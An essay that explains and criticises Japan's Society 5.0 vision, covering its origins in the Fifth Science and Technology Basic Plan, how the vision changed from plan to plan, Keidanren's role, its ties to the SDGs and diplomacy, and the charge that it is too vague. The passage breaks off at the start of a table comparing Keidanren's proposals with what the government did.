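# Society 5.0: the origins, meaning and critiques of Japan's national vision

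## Where the idea of a fifth society came from

In 2016, the Japanese government gave the name Society 5.0 to the society it wanted science and technology to bring about. In this "super-smart society", linked computer systems would use data from the physical world to give each person the goods and services they need. It is called 5.0 because it would be the fifth kind of society, after hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies.

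The name "Society 5.0" comes from Japan's fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan. The Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995 requires the government to write five-year plans for science policy. Officials use these plans to set spending targets, name the broad fields or problems that should come first, and let universities and companies know what to expect, but not to choose individual research projects. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body that stands above the separate ministries, drafts the plans. It took up that position in 2001 under an earlier name. In 2014 parliament added "innovation" to the name and widened the council's powers so that it could run research programmes with its own budget. CSTI's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015) is dated 18 December 2015, and the cabinet adopted the plan on 22 January 2016.

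### The pressures behind the Fifth Plan

Much of the report's first chapter lists Japan's problems. The birth rate was falling, the population was ageing and the countryside was emptying. Social security costs were rising while roads, bridges and pipes wore out. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 had shown how heavily the economy depended on cheap and steady energy. Rebuilding was still under way, and the country had to expect more earthquakes and eruptions.

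The list of problems also included science. Japan had the second-largest number of Nobel laureates in the natural sciences in the twenty-first century, but its research papers were falling in international rankings of number and quality. Many able students hesitated to start a doctorate. Government spending on research had missed its targets since the Second Plan. The nuclear accident of 2011 and a recent case of research fraud had also reduced public trust in scientists.

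*Challenges in Realizing a Super Smart Society Supported by the IoT*, part of the science ministry's (MEXT) white paper for 2016, made the case for a new kind of society. It argued that conventional approaches were struggling with rural depopulation, a shrinking workforce and growing medical bills, so hope had to rest on innovation, particularly in information technology.

The technology they had most in mind was the Internet of Things: ordinary objects, such as machines, vehicles and electricity meters, with sensors and a network connection that let them send data about their own state and surroundings and often receive instructions. Other governments had already built industrial programmes around such technology, and the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation compared its own proposal with three of them: Germany's Industry 4.0, which connects and automates factories; the Advanced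 Manufacturing Partnership in the United States, which brings companies, universities and federal agencies together on new production methods; and Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to move Chinese industry into more advanced products. The council saw all three as focused on manufacturing, whereas Japan would also connect transport, health care, finance and public services.

The council also had a commercial motive. A country that ages first can sell what it learns to countries that age later, and the council wrote of exporting proven "system packages" and turning ageing, energy shortages and the risk of disasters into strengths.

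### From chosen technologies to social problems

The fullest account of how the plan took shape comes from Yuko Harayama, an economist who helped to write it. She had been a deputy director for science and technology at the OECD, and became an executive member of the council in March 2013. In *Japan's Innovation Systems at the Crossroads*, Carraz and Harayama explain Society 5.0 as the end of a long move away from picking technologies.

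While Japan was catching up with the West, choosing which technologies to back worked because foreign leaders had already shown which ones to pursue. The standard example is a project to master very large-scale integrated circuits, the dense chips modern computers depend on. By Carraz and Harayama's figures, it ran from 1975 to 1985 and cost 130 billion yen, of which the state paid 22 percent. The major Japanese electronics firms all took part and emerged as world leaders. The standard counterexample is the Fifth Generation Computer Project of the 1980s, which aimed to produce a wholly new kind of machine and break IBM's dominance. Microprocessors improved so fast that its goals were obsolete before it finished. Once Japanese firms had reached the frontier, they had no one left to copy, and officials had no special ability to predict what would come next.

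The Basic Plans show that the government adjusted to this rather slowly. In the First (1996–2000), it set aside 17 trillion yen, mainly to enlarge the existing research system. In the Second, it raised the sum to 24 trillion and still named four favoured fields: life sciences, information technology, environmental science, and nanotechnology with new materials. The Third, at 25 trillion, put more weight on competition for funds and on the independence of young researchers. The first major change came with the Fourth, which began in the year of the earthquake. The government organised it around problems to solve, including recovery from the disaster.

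For the Fifth Plan, the council's executive members started with brainstorming sessions, alongside a formal review of twenty years of plans and a comparison with policies abroad. They decided that the fundamental difficulty was preparing for a future nobody could foresee. Society 5.0 grew out of the part of the plan on future industry and society. In *Society 5.0*, a 2017 interview in the technology journal of the electronics company Hitachi, Harayama described the change as a reversal, saying that planners should first ask what kind of society would make people happy and treat digital technology as a means to it. She also called stronger industrial competitiveness an urgent task, given Japan's weak labour productivity and declining workforce.

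In 2020, the Canadian political scientist Carin Holroyd described Society 5.0 as the label for a joint plan by government, business and universities to respond to Japan's social and economic problems and secure the country's lead in a technological revolution.

The council did turn towards social problems, but Harayama's account slightly oversimplifies the change. The council still listed the technologies it meant to back, from cybersecurity and artificial intelligence to robots, sensors and quantum devices. It now justified backing each one on the grounds that the planned systems needed it or that Japan was already good at it. The council also doubted whether the wider shift to innovation policy, begun under the Fourth Plan, had gone far enough.

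### The Japanese information society

Stories in which technology moves society from one stage to the next had circulated in Japan for half a century before the Fifth Plan. In an abstract for the German Institute for Japanese Studies' *Imagined Futures in Japan & Beyond* (2024), Volker Elis of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg traces the idea of an "information society" to 1963 and a private study group in Kyoto around the anthropologist Umesao Tadao. Its members included a government official, Hayashi Yūjirō, and the science fiction writer Komatsu Sakyō, and the group went on to help design the 1970 world exposition in Osaka. The idea shaped government programmes for years, although Elis finds that the group's members wanted quite different things and that the idea remained ambiguous and at points inconsistent.

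Yoneji Masuda (1905–95) turned the idea into something a government could plan for. He was a pioneer of computerisation who wrote reports for the Japanese state in the 1960s and 1970s, including "The Plan for Information Society: A National Goal toward the Year 2000" (1972). New Learning Online's *Yoneji Masuda on the Information Society* reprints part of his best-known book, published in English in 1980. In it, Masuda wrote that there had been three types of society: hunting, agricultural and industrial. New technology had usually driven the change from one to the next. The steam engine had multiplied the production of goods, and computers combined with communications would do the same for knowledge, creating a fourth type of society. He expected its economy to centre on information, produced by a public computer infrastructure and by the users themselves, and voluntary communities to replace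 businesses as the most important actor in society.

Adding one more stage gives the council's sequence, with the same order and the same driving force. Masuda had also made the next stage a national goal. This similarity does not prove that the council's members took the sequence from him. They credited nobody, and the scheme was widely known by the end of the century, so they more likely drew on shared ideas than on any one book. Sugita (1998), in *The Sections of Contemporary Technological Society*, described the same four stages in a single sentence as the main course of civilisation. That example comes from close to Umesao, who was the first director of the National Museum of Ethnology in Osaka, where Sugita worked.

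Sugita also guessed at what would follow the information society. He thought people were already suffering from the speed of change and would come to want a happy or tranquil society, one of "spiritual security". This was effectively a fifth stage, though he did not number it as one, and he described it eighteen years before the plan. It is similar to Harayama's talk of happiness.

The idea of a new stage of history may also appeal most when the current one has stopped producing growth. The sociologist Takatoshi Imada (1984) observed in *Advanced Information Society and the Transfiguration of Industrial Society* that the "advanced information society" grew into a social movement at the start of the 1980s, when the rich economies had been stagnating since the mid-1970s. Society 5.0 followed a much longer stagnation in Japan, although two cases are weak evidence of a pattern.

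### Five stages in a footnote

In the English text of its report, the council described the five-stage sequence in one sentence of a footnote. It explained that the name refers to the new society that scientific and technological innovation will create after the four earlier ones. The council gave no dates there and no criteria for distinguishing the stages.

Harayama distinguished the five societies in her interview. In Society 1.0, people hunt and gather in harmony with nature. In Society 2.0, they farm, organise themselves and build nations. Society 3.0 has industry and mass production, and Society 4.0 gains value by connecting intangible assets in information networks. Society 5.0 is "an information society built upon Society 4.0" that aims for human-centred prosperity. MEXT (2023) presented the sequence to the public as a cartoon, with the spread of farming and the steam engine as turning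 points.

The first four stages differ in how people live and produce, while the fifth is set apart by its aim of being prosperous and human-centred. An archaeologist can establish whether a society farmed, but whether a society achieves this aim depends on how well things turn out and on who is judging. An information society could fail to achieve it and still be an information society.

Sugita warned that not every society passes through the first four stages, and that in Japan farming and industry continued within the information society but were changed by it. Later stages add to earlier ones more than they replace them. The stages also differ greatly in length, since farming societies lasted for millennia and the information society was only a few decades old when the council announced its successor.

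*Sociedad 5.0* (Ortega, 2019), a paper for the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, distinguishes the fifth society from the fourth by how information becomes knowledge. People do this work in the fourth society, while machines do most of it in the fifth, in people's service. The difference is observable, but it is one of degree rather than kind, and it leaves open how much of the work machines must do before a society counts as the fifth.

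The government's own staff were not satisfied either. In September 2020 the council's secretariat presented the Cabinet Office's *目指すべき Society 5.0 の姿* (2020) (roughly, "The Society 5.0 to aim for") to the experts preparing the next plan. The secretariat acknowledged that ordinary citizens found Society 5.0 hard to picture and that few people could say from experience how it differed from 4.0. It proposed a stricter definition in which digital technology was necessary but not sufficient for Society 5.0, and a country that merely added more of it would reach "Society 4.5".

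The argument behind that phrase rests on economic history. According to the secretariat, Japan had been the most successful country of Society 3.0. When computers came, Japanese firms used them to run their existing procedures, often on separate systems that locked each customer to one supplier, while American and Chinese companies invented new ways of doing business. The secretariat concluded that Society 4.0 was not an extension of 3.0, and that 5.0 would not be an extension of 4.0. Society 5.0 would require changes in commercial practice, law and education, and possibly in the form of the company and the family. This is a better case for a break between stages than anything in the footnote. It also shows how closely the sequence is tied to Japan, which was most successful in the third stage, did badly in the fourth and hopes to lead in the fifth.

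The number has caused confusion because "Society 5.0" sounds like the next step after "Industry 4.0", and the council encouraged this mistake by introducing the two together. Industry 4.0 refers to a fourth industrial revolution, after steam, electric mass production and electronics. The Japanese count covers whole societies, and puts all of industrialisation into its third stage. As the idea neared its tenth anniversary, Yasuhiro Kinoshita examined it from the viewpoint of the history of technology and argued that the common view of Society 5.0 as a direct product of the Fourth Industrial Revolution does not necessarily match the intent behind it.

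Announcing a historical stage before it arrives is also odd. Early farmers did not know that they were beginning Society 2.0, and the secretariat quoted a saying that even a turning point of history is everyday life to those who live through it. Masuda, however, did announce the information society early, and he was partly right. Users now produce a vast amount of information themselves, but voluntary communities have not displaced the company. His record therefore supports forecasts about technology better than forecasts about the social order, and Society 5.0 is mostly about the social order. MEXT conceded in 2016 that the full picture was difficult to describe and that Japan had so far seen only "a fragment" of it.

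Harayama replies to all this that the number is a label for a goal. She told her interviewer that nobody could say what the world would look like in five years, so the council chose to indicate a direction, and that the wording in the plan was a starting point for citizens to develop. She compared it with the "national innovation system", a concept in economics. That concept was loosely defined when it entered OECD discussions and became clearer through years of exchange between researchers and officials. MEXT gave a similar reason in its white paper, saying that the whole nation needed to share a vision if Japan was to achieve it first.

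Treating Society 5.0 as a goal protects it from historians' objections, because nobody can refute a goal by pointing out that some societies skipped a stage. But it also means the four earlier stages lend it no support. That farming followed hunting is no reason to expect that comfort for people of every age and region will follow the internet. The cartoon suggests otherwise by showing a steam engine and automated tractors in one unbroken line.

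## What "super-smart society" means, and whether it is too vague

If Society 5.0 is a goal, people need some way to tell when it has been reached. The Government of Japan's *科学技術基本計画* (2016), the Japanese text of the Fifth Plan, officially defines a super-smart society as one that provides necessary goods and services to the people who need them, when they need them and in the amount they need. Under this definition, such a society also responds in detail to many kinds of social need, gives everyone access to high-quality services, and lets people lead lively and comfortable lives whatever their age, sex, region or language.

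The first part of this definition closely resembles Toyota's description of just-in-time production, in which each component reaches the assembly line only when workers need it, although the council wanted to reach beyond manufacturing. The principle is harder to apply to a whole society because factory managers know which components they need from a production schedule, and no such schedule exists for the needs of more than 120 million people. The government expected computers to work out those needs from data, in some cases before people had expressed them.

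### How the loop works

The plan's method is to join "cyberspace" (computers and the networks between them) to "physical space" (the world of people and things). MEXT's *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023) explains this as gathering varied data in physical space and storing it in cyberspace, for example on supercomputers. Engineers call this arrangement a cyber-physical system, and it works as a loop.

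The technologies that the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation chose to support correspond to the steps of this loop. Sensors collect information from people and things. The council had in mind data on traffic and the environment, three-dimensional maps, records of what people do, and figures from factories and farms. Networks carry the data to computers, where software looks for patterns and predicts what will happen or what would help. The computer then gives a person advice or sends a signal to actuators, the motors and other devices that turn it into movement. Sensors record the resulting change in the physical world, and the loop starts again. Some of the computing has to happen on the spot, which engineers call edge computing, because sending data to a distant data centre and back would take too long when a car needs to brake.

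A thermostat goes through the same steps with one sensor and one boiler. The council wanted to connect many such loops so that they could use each other's data. Harayama called this a "system of systems" in her slides for a January 2017 talk.

In the Fifth Plan, the government wrote that shrinking and ageing communities needed to keep their public transport, medical care and shops. It proposed more compact towns and a transport system that anyone could use easily.

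An elderly resident books a ride to the clinic. Satellite positioning shows where the town's two minibuses are, and a roadside sensor detects snow on the pass. A shared computer receives this information along with the clinic's appointment list. Its software groups passengers going the same way and calculates that moving one appointment by twenty minutes would avoid a second trip. It sends the route to the driver and the new time to the clinic and the patient. On the way, the bus transmits its actual speed, and the software uses the difference from its forecast to improve the next day's plan.

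Much of this is an ordinary booking app. Its connections to other systems would make it part of a super-smart society. It connects to the clinic, and could also connect to the electricity network so that the buses charge when local solar panels produce more than the town uses. A neighbour with a car could also take bookings, since the council wanted anyone to be able to provide services as well as receive them.

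The connections also cause most of the difficulties. The clinic's appointments are private medical information. If the software sends the bus onto a closed road, somebody has to be liable. An attack on the booking system could leave patients waiting in the snow. The council warned that joining the two spaces would make cyberattacks do more physical damage, and it wanted engineers to build in security from the planning stage. Less obviously, a resident who stopped going out when the buses stopped produces no travel data, so software that estimates need from past journeys will estimate that person's need as zero.

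### Eleven systems and a platform

The council did not think everything could be connected at once, so it started with 11 separate systems from its strategy for 2015, intending to improve each one and join them in stages. The three "core" systems were to be intelligent transport, energy supply and use, and new manufacturing. The council said it chose these because they would speed up connections with other systems and make Japanese industry more competitive.

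The other eight covered community care for older people, the food supply chain, "smart production" (mainly farming), the development of new materials, the upkeep of roads and other infrastructure, resilience to natural disasters, environmental data, and hospitality. The council wanted to link the first three of these to the core systems as soon as possible. Each system had its own tasks, and the people working on different systems were to share their successes and problems.

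The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's *諮問第８号「科学技術イノベーション総合戦略２０１６について」に対する答申* (2016), its advice on the following year's strategy, grouped the systems by the problem they addressed. It put transport under ageing and depopulation, alongside community care, and farming under a secure supply of energy, resources and food. Coverage was uneven, with about nine pages on energy and about two on the food chain.

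Alongside the 11 systems, the council planned a "super smart society service platform", roughly a set of shared rules and services. It would include common security technology, a way of managing risks, and standard data formats and connections, so that a clinic's software could exchange information with a bus company's. The state would contribute data and services such as satellite positioning, maps, weather data and a system for verifying identity online. The council also wanted tools to measure the platform's effects on society and its social costs, and changes to the law on privacy, liability and new kinds of business.

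Tetsuya Kurebayashi (紅林), who took part in drafting the plan, gave the platform a larger role. In *Society5.0の実現に向けたプラットフォームのあり方*, he presented it as a national platform for getting through a period of unpredictable upheaval. That helps to explain why the council wanted it to support services that nobody had yet thought of. The council also expected it to later connect companies' personnel, accounting and legal departments, and people's labour and ideas. With all of these included, it is hard to name an activity that would fall outside the scheme.

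### What it shares with similar ideas

Industry 4.0 uses the same loop, but inside factories and between them and their suppliers. It corresponds roughly to new manufacturing, one of the 11 systems in the Japanese plan.

A smart city applies the loop to one place. The Cabinet Office's English web page on Society 5.0 calls smart cities a "vanguard" for it. MEXT's *科学技術・イノベーション政策の展開* (2026) also describes them as the places that will achieve Society 5.0 first, and repeats the aim of spreading them across Japan and the world. Smart cities and Society 5.0 differ mainly in scale, although a national scheme also has to cover farms, supply chains and other things that no city controls.

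The information society is harder to separate from Society 5.0. Ortega distinguishes them by saying that machines take over more of the analysis in Society 5.0, but this is a difference of degree, and factories had automatic control decades before the Fifth Plan. The newer element is the connection between fields. For example, a bus route might change with a clinic's appointments, and both might change with the weather. By this standard, a country with excellent but separate systems for transport, energy and health would still be an information society.

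The European Commission introduced Industry 5.0 in early 2021 as an industrial policy intended to add worker welfare, sustainability and resilience to the technological aims of Industry 4.0. Like Society 5.0, it is presented as putting people first, but it is much narrower because it doesn't cover services outside industry, such as local transport.

### How the official wording changed

The best-known definition of Society 5.0 differs from the one in the Fifth Plan. The Cabinet Office defines Society 5.0 as "a human-centered society" that combines economic development with solving social problems by closely integrating cyberspace and physical space. The office puts this definition in quotation marks and credits it to the plan, where it says the government first proposed Society 5.0. MEXT gives the same wording.

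The Japanese text that the cabinet adopted contains neither the definition nor the usual term for "human-centred" (人間中心). The nearest passages describe bringing prosperity to the people who make up society and, in another chapter, building systems that solve problems and produce growth at the same time.

Nemoto (2016), in *Industrial-Academia-Government Cooperation in the 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan*, already called Society 5.0 "human-centric", and Harayama put people at the core of it in her slides. So officials probably did not invent a new purpose years later, but they did credit a popular summary to a document that does not contain it. The change still matters because the 2016 definition is about what people receive. "Human-centred" could mean that people's interests come first or that people make the decisions, and a system that guesses needs in advance might satisfy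 only the first meaning.

The cabinet adopted the Sixth Plan on 26 March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Society 5.0 now had to be sustainable, safe, resilient against unpredictable threats, and able to provide "diverse well-being" for each person. In the Government of Japan's summary, *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画（概要）*, well-being includes education that develops everyone's abilities, varied ways of working, and taking an active part in society throughout a hundred-year life. It also includes being able to keep one's dreams and always feel affirmed in one's community.

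The mechanism also became more ambitious. The government now wanted a "digital twin" of every element of society, meaning a computer model kept up to date with data from the real thing. Planners would redesign businesses, cities and regions in the model, then make the changes in the physical world. The Cabinet Office adds that citizens should play a central role in decisions, which at least settles on one meaning of "human-centred". The eleven systems were a large project with boundaries, whereas it is not clear what a digital twin of a family or a neighbourhood would contain.

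In the same summary, the Government of Japan found that digitalisation had become an end in itself in the previous years, and that organisations had mostly used it to do existing work more efficiently, leaving its real power unused. The government took this criticism of how Japan had used the technology as a reason to pursue Society 5.0 more seriously, but it came at the end of the five years in which the Fifth Plan was supposed to move the country in a different direction.

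The name then became less prominent. In its innovation strategy for 2025, the Cabinet Office put the measures for achieving Society 5.0 in an annex, while the main text covered topics such as economic security, research capacity and support for innovation. In January 2026 the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation discussed its draft of the Seventh Plan, *第７期「科学技術・イノベーション基本計画」（素案）* (2026). The draft opened with a chapter on basic ideas, then turned to reviving Japanese science, concentrating on chosen technologies, and linking science with national security.

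The cabinet adopted the Seventh Plan on 27 March 2026. The official summary, the Cabinet Office's *第７期「科学技術・イノベーション基本計画」のポイント*, does not mention Society 5.0. It describes a prosperous, safe and secure society that has lasting growth, can solve social problems, protects national security and lets each person pursue well-being in their own way. This keeps much of the 2021 description but leaves out the joining of cyberspace and physical space.

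The new priorities are clearer from the investment targets and the choice of technologies. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026), reported that this was the first Basic Plan to call for research on technology with both military and civilian uses. The target for combined public and private investment rose from 120 trillion to 180 trillion yen. The Cabinet Office lists 17 fields, from shipbuilding and defence to quantum technology and space, and promises concentrated support for selected technologies. Society 5.0 grew out of a long move away from choosing technologies, which the government has now partly reversed.

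Japan has not formally abandoned Society 5.0. MEXT's *科学とイノベーションが切り拓く我が国の未来* (2026), the introduction to that year's white paper, presents it as the theme of the Fifth Plan and says the Sixth developed it further. The ministry chose a different theme for the Seventh, the shrinking distance between science and business.

### The charge of vagueness

The objection is that Society 5.0 has no test of success and that its description changes with each plan. A goal that guides public spending needs such a test, because otherwise nobody can tell progress from failure. If both criticisms are right, Society 5.0 is a poor guide to spending, and no government will ever have to admit that it missed the goal.

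The claim that there is no test for a super-smart society is too strong. Each of the 11 systems had tasks to complete, and the council was to set detailed targets in its yearly strategies. The government also promised indicators for the whole plan, to be checked every year. In *第6期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画で意図された研究評価の特徴と課題*, a paper on how officials evaluate the plans, Takaya (高谷, 2021) notes that the Cabinet Office had published reviews of both the Fourth and the Fifth. The Cabinet Office's web page on the new plan, *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画*, lists several volumes of commissioned research on the Sixth Plan's progress and the preparation of the Seventh.

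The trouble is what the government chose to measure. The numerical targets in the Government of Japan's Fifth Plan include:

- 10 percent more university teachers under the age of 40
- 10 percent of Japanese research papers among the most cited tenth
- 50 percent more money from companies for joint research with universities and national institutes
- twice as many stock market listings of research-based start-ups
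- total research spending of at least 4 percent of GDP, including 1 percent from the government

Japan could meet all of these targets without adding a bus in a mountain town, or provide good services to everyone without meeting any of them. The targets measure the research system, and the plan itself includes no test of whether Japan has become the society the government described.

The research targets show why tests are useful. By the Cabinet Office's figures, Japan fell from fourth place in the world for top research papers in the early 2000s to thirteenth in 2021–2023, and the government is using this embarrassing fall to argue for reform and more money. Society 5.0 has no similar measure. Calling it human-centred does not help, because a ride company, a hospital and a tax office could all use that phrase without changing anything they do. An official rule that residents may always refuse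 the computer's plan and speak to a person could be checked.

Changing the description is a less serious problem. A pandemic is a good reason to care more about resilience, and a government that kept the same goal through one would deserve criticism too. But the government broadened the goal in 2021 without first establishing how much of the 2016 version Japan had achieved, which made failure harder to detect.

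Defenders can also reject the demand for a test by arguing that a vision exists to coordinate people. This argument has some merit, because a clinic has little reason to adopt a common data format unless it expects the bus company to adopt it too, and a shared vision can create that expectation. Harayama's slides also describe preparing for the future through social experiments and learning, which is difficult if officials fix every target in advance.

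Officials could still measure the results of coordination by counting how many of the 11 systems exchange data, how many towns use the common formats, and how often information from one field changes a decision in another. The finding that organisations had mostly digitalised their existing work suggests that the results in 2021 would have been disappointing, but it can't replace the counts. People can also coordinate around a vision only if they can picture it, and the council's secretariat admitted in 2020 that ordinary citizens found this one hard to picture.

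The government could have based better tests on the definition. Since region and age are not supposed to matter, it could track how long an 80-year-old takes to reach a doctor in a mountain town and in Tokyo, and set a date for narrowing the gap. Society 5.0 is vague partly because the government never turned its fairly concrete promises into such measures. That left ministries, companies and diplomats free to present a wide range of projects as steps towards it.

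## Keidanren, the development goals and diplomacy: whose vision is it?

Keidanren (the Japan Business Federation), the main lobby of Japan's large companies, made the most use of this freedom. On its web page *What is Society 5.0*, Keidanren claims that it first proposed the concept and that the Fifth Plan then incorporated it.

Keidanren gave a different account at the time. Its proposal *Toward realization of the new economy and society* (2016), published three months after the cabinet adopted the plan, credited the plan with introducing Society 5.0. Yoshimura (2016), a Keidanren official, likewise presented the proposal as following the plan. In a 2018 footnote, Keidanren gave a third account, crediting the private-sector members of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. That fits Harayama's account of brainstorming among the council's members and may explain why Keidanren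 came to think of the idea as its own.

### From optimisation to imagination

In its 2016 proposal, Keidanren described five "walls" Japan had to break through. The first was that ministries planned separately, so Keidanren wanted a national strategy, a think tank with private-sector members, and a "Society 5.0 Realization Council" to bring government departments and industry together. The second was that regulations could obstruct innovation, so it asked for rules that made data easier to use and further reform of those on automated cars, drones and robots. The third was technology, where it wanted the government to keep its promise to spend 1 percent of GDP on research, or 26 trillion yen over five years, and to maintain and expand tax relief for companies' research. The last two were a shortage of skilled people and a lack of public acceptance, for which it proposed better IT teaching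 from primary school onwards and research on ethical questions as broad as the meaning of happiness.

Keidanren became more ambitious in *Revitalizing Japan by Realizing Society 5.0* (2017). The information society had made individual industries more efficient, and Keidanren now wanted to use data to optimise society as a whole. It proposed joint projects with the government in five areas: cities, regions, infrastructure, goods and services, and cyberspace. In the cities project, sensors would show what was happening across a city in real time, and a shared platform would be ready for the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. Keidanren's expected results included doubling GDP per head and "zero difference" in quality of life between cities and regions. The quality-of-life goal is close to the test that the Fifth Plan lacked, although Keidanren's overview gave no date for it or way of measuring it.

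Keidanren made its biggest change to the idea in November 2018, with *Society 5.0: Co-creating the Future*. It argued that "super smart society" described only one aspect of Society 5.0, which it redefined as an "Imagination Society". In such a society, people from many backgrounds supply the ideas, and digital technology helps them meet social needs and produce something of value.

Keidanren argued for this because it expected AI to give people access to abilities from anywhere, as the internet had done for information. Someone who drives badly, or not at all, could use a car that drives better than most people. Once anyone could obtain such abilities, people would need ideas about how to use them, which for Keidanren meant noticing needs in society and turning them into "real business".

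In the government's definition, people receive the goods and services they need, while in Keidanren's version they are closer to entrepreneurs, as one might expect from a business lobby. Keidanren also changed its mind. Twenty-one months after proposing to optimise the whole of society, it promised to liberate people from the focus on efficiency, and from inequality, by spreading wealth and information through society rather than letting them collect in particular companies. That is a striking promise from an association of large companies, and in the English edition Keidanren named no tax or competition rule to achieve it.

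A January 2019 article on the World Economic Forum's website, *Modern society has reached its limits. Society 5.0 will liberate us*, presented the new definition to an international audience. It also reported that Keidanren was urging the government to build the infrastructure to link people's health and medical data and make it available to "various actors". Health services could then analyse data from a person's whole life and offer care before an illness developed.

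Such records could help a doctor meeting a patient for the first time. But "various actors" could include a hospital, an insurer and an app company, which have very different reasons for wanting to know who is likely to fall ill. Keidanren had written in its 2018 report that individuals would manage their own data, which would address much of this worry if that meant they could refuse access. *Business at OECD (BIAC) Health Resilience Campaign 2023* (2023) lists four Keidanren proposals on health care in Society 5.0 between March 2018 and February 2023.

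### "Society 5.0 for SDGs"

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals for 2030, divided into 169 targets, that the United Nations adopted in 2015. Keidanren tied Society 5.0 to them under the slogan "Society 5.0 for SDGs" in November 2017, when it revised its *Charter of Corporate Behavior* (2017), its code of conduct for members since 1991.

People in government were also linking Society 5.0 to the development goals. In May 2017, six months before Keidanren's revised charter, the foreign ministry's science adviser, Teruo Kishi, gave the foreign minister a proposal recommending four ways of using science to reach the goals. The first was to create the world's future through Society 5.0 (Yoshimura and Nagasato, 2018).

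Tomoko Hasegawa, who led Keidanren's work on the goals, said in a Dentsu-ho interview, *SDGsを軸に「企業行動憲章」を大幅改定 経団連が日本の企業に求めるコトとは*, that Society 5.0 and the goals pointed in very similar directions, and that Japan should show the world how to reach the goals through Society 5.0. Keidanren's 2018 report described how this might happen in nine fields. For example, remote medicine would bring good health care to isolated places, and small local power grids would supply affordable energy. Farmers, shippers and shops would share data on stocks and sales to reduce food waste.

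Keidanren called Society 5.0 "a prerequisite for many of the SDGs", but conceded that it was not enough by itself. "Prerequisite" is too strong. Countries have provided clean water and primary schooling, both among the goals, without artificial intelligence or a national data platform. A more modest and believable claim would be that the technology might make some goals cheaper to reach.

The match also probably didn't commit companies to much. The charter's ten principles cover matters such as fair competition, human rights, working conditions and the environment. Member companies pledge to follow the charter's spirit on their own initiative. It contains no numerical targets or deadlines, and *The Evolution of Strategic CSR through SDGs*, published by HURIGHTS OSAKA in 2018, calls it an "aspirational code of conduct".

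After the revision, Keidanren surveyed its members and compiled a collection of innovations that contributed to the goals, according to its progress report of December 2018. A company can contribute to such a collection by describing a product it already sells. In the preface to the *Charter of Corporate Behavior* (2022), Keidanren wrote that the number of companies building the goals into their management had steadily increased. That increase does not show whether emissions or poverty fell.

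The charter does include some expectations that may cost companies money. Top managers are to take responsibility when their company violates the charter and loses society's trust, and to encourage suppliers to follow its principles. These expectations may matter more in Japan than elsewhere. The Tokyo Foundation's *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of the SDGs* (2019) describes corporate responsibility in Japan as largely led by business, whereas in Europe new laws and policies prompted it. Still, the charter sets out no penalty for members that ignore it. This evidence suggests that the slogan mostly gave existing business a new label, with some pressure towards better conduct. Keidanren was still using the slogan in November 2023, when Ikeda's *Achieving the SDGs through Society 5.0* (2023) presented it as part of the federation's approach to a sustainable society.

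### The idea abroad

Japan was the partner country of the CeBIT technology fair in Hannover in March 2017, and 118 Japanese companies took part, more than ten times as many as the year before. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe spoke at the welcome evening, with Chancellor Angela Merkel present. In his *Address by H.E. Mr. Shinzo Abe, Prime Minister of Japan* (2017), he described the five societies as chapters of human history and invited Germany to write the fifth with Japan "from the very first page".

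Abe spent much of the speech on more practical matters, asking for common technical standards, shared curricula, exchanges between smaller companies, and an early trade agreement between Japan and the European Union. Society 5.0 gave these requests a common theme. It was also useful to exhibitors. Hitachi (2017) announced that its technologies at the fair would contribute to both Industry 4.0 in Germany and Society 5.0 in Japan.

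The idea reached its highest diplomatic level in 2019, when Japan chaired the G20, a group of major economies. Business representatives met in Tokyo that March as the "B20" and issued the *B20 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendations "Society 5.0 for SDGs"* (2019). Keidanren (2019) lists the seven principles they adopted, including that business should lead.

Governments were more careful. In June the G20's trade and digital economy ministers only took note of the recommendations "as a voice of the business sector" and recognised that countries held different views on them, according to an extract that JPNIC (2019) reproduced. The national leaders, meeting in Osaka later that month, did endorse the broader idea in a declaration that "The World and Japan" Database (2019) reprints. They wrote that they "share the notion of a human-centered future society" and noted that Japan was promoting it as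 Society 5.0. This wording committed no government to anything, but it put Japan's term into a text that China, the United States and the European Union all accepted.

Keidanren called this "a significant achievement". According to a scorecard on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's website, the G20's texts reflected 61 of 119 B20 requests, partly reflected 28 and did not reflect 30. These figures show agreement more than influence, because governments would have supported some of the requests anyway. Members of the C20, the civil society forum, gave the leaders only one point out of five on the digital economy, Japan Press Weekly reported. They objected that the leaders treated the free flow of data as good because it helped growth and gave human rights a low priority, and they said the leaders should have regulated companies.

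Osaka was also due to host the 2025 World Expo. In its programme for 2019, Keidanren named the Expo among the national events it wanted to succeed, but listed its action plan for Society 5.0 separately.

Society 5.0 attracted little academic interest in China. Chinese urban planning researchers reported in 2023 that a search for "Society 5.0" found about 2,935 English-language papers from 2016 to 2022, but only 27 in China's main academic database. They disputed its supporters' arguments, claiming that Society 5.0 is only an advanced information society and neglects ecology. They also cited other critics' fears of monopolies, unemployment and a loss of human agency, and pointed to two troubled smart-city projects, in Toronto and in Songdo, South Korea.

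The first group contains a fair point about the weak boundary between the fourth and fifth societies, but the charge about ecology overlooks the Fifth Plan's systems for energy and environmental data. The two cities show what can go wrong with smart cities in general, since neither was a Japanese project. To explain the silence in China, the researchers also cited Japan's failure to answer for its wartime crimes, which in their view disqualified it from proposing an ideal society. That may explain why some readers distrust the idea, but it is not an objection to the idea itself. The silence may also have been simple indifference. China's international broadcaster, at least, treated the subject neutrally in Guo (2019), *What is 'Society 5.0' at the G20 summit?*

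### Does industry drive the vision?

Critics who say that Society 5.0 serves industry can argue that business people sit on the council that drafts the Basic Plans, that Keidanren's proposals match what the government then does, and that companies gain the most. If all three claims are true, "human-centred" may be little more than an attractive name for industrial policy.

The first premise is true, and Keidanren's footnote credits the council's private-sector members with the idea. But the prime minister chairs the council, and Harayama, who did much to explain Society 5.0, is an economist. A committee on research investment that the government set up in June 2016 is better evidence of Keidanren's access. Its chair, Sadayuki Sakakibara, also chaired Keidanren. Five months later, Keidanren published a request for more research money, and the committee took up part of it in its final report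 that December.

Yoshimura and Nagasato give the dates and sums needed to test the second premise:

| Keidanren's proposal | What the government or parliament did |
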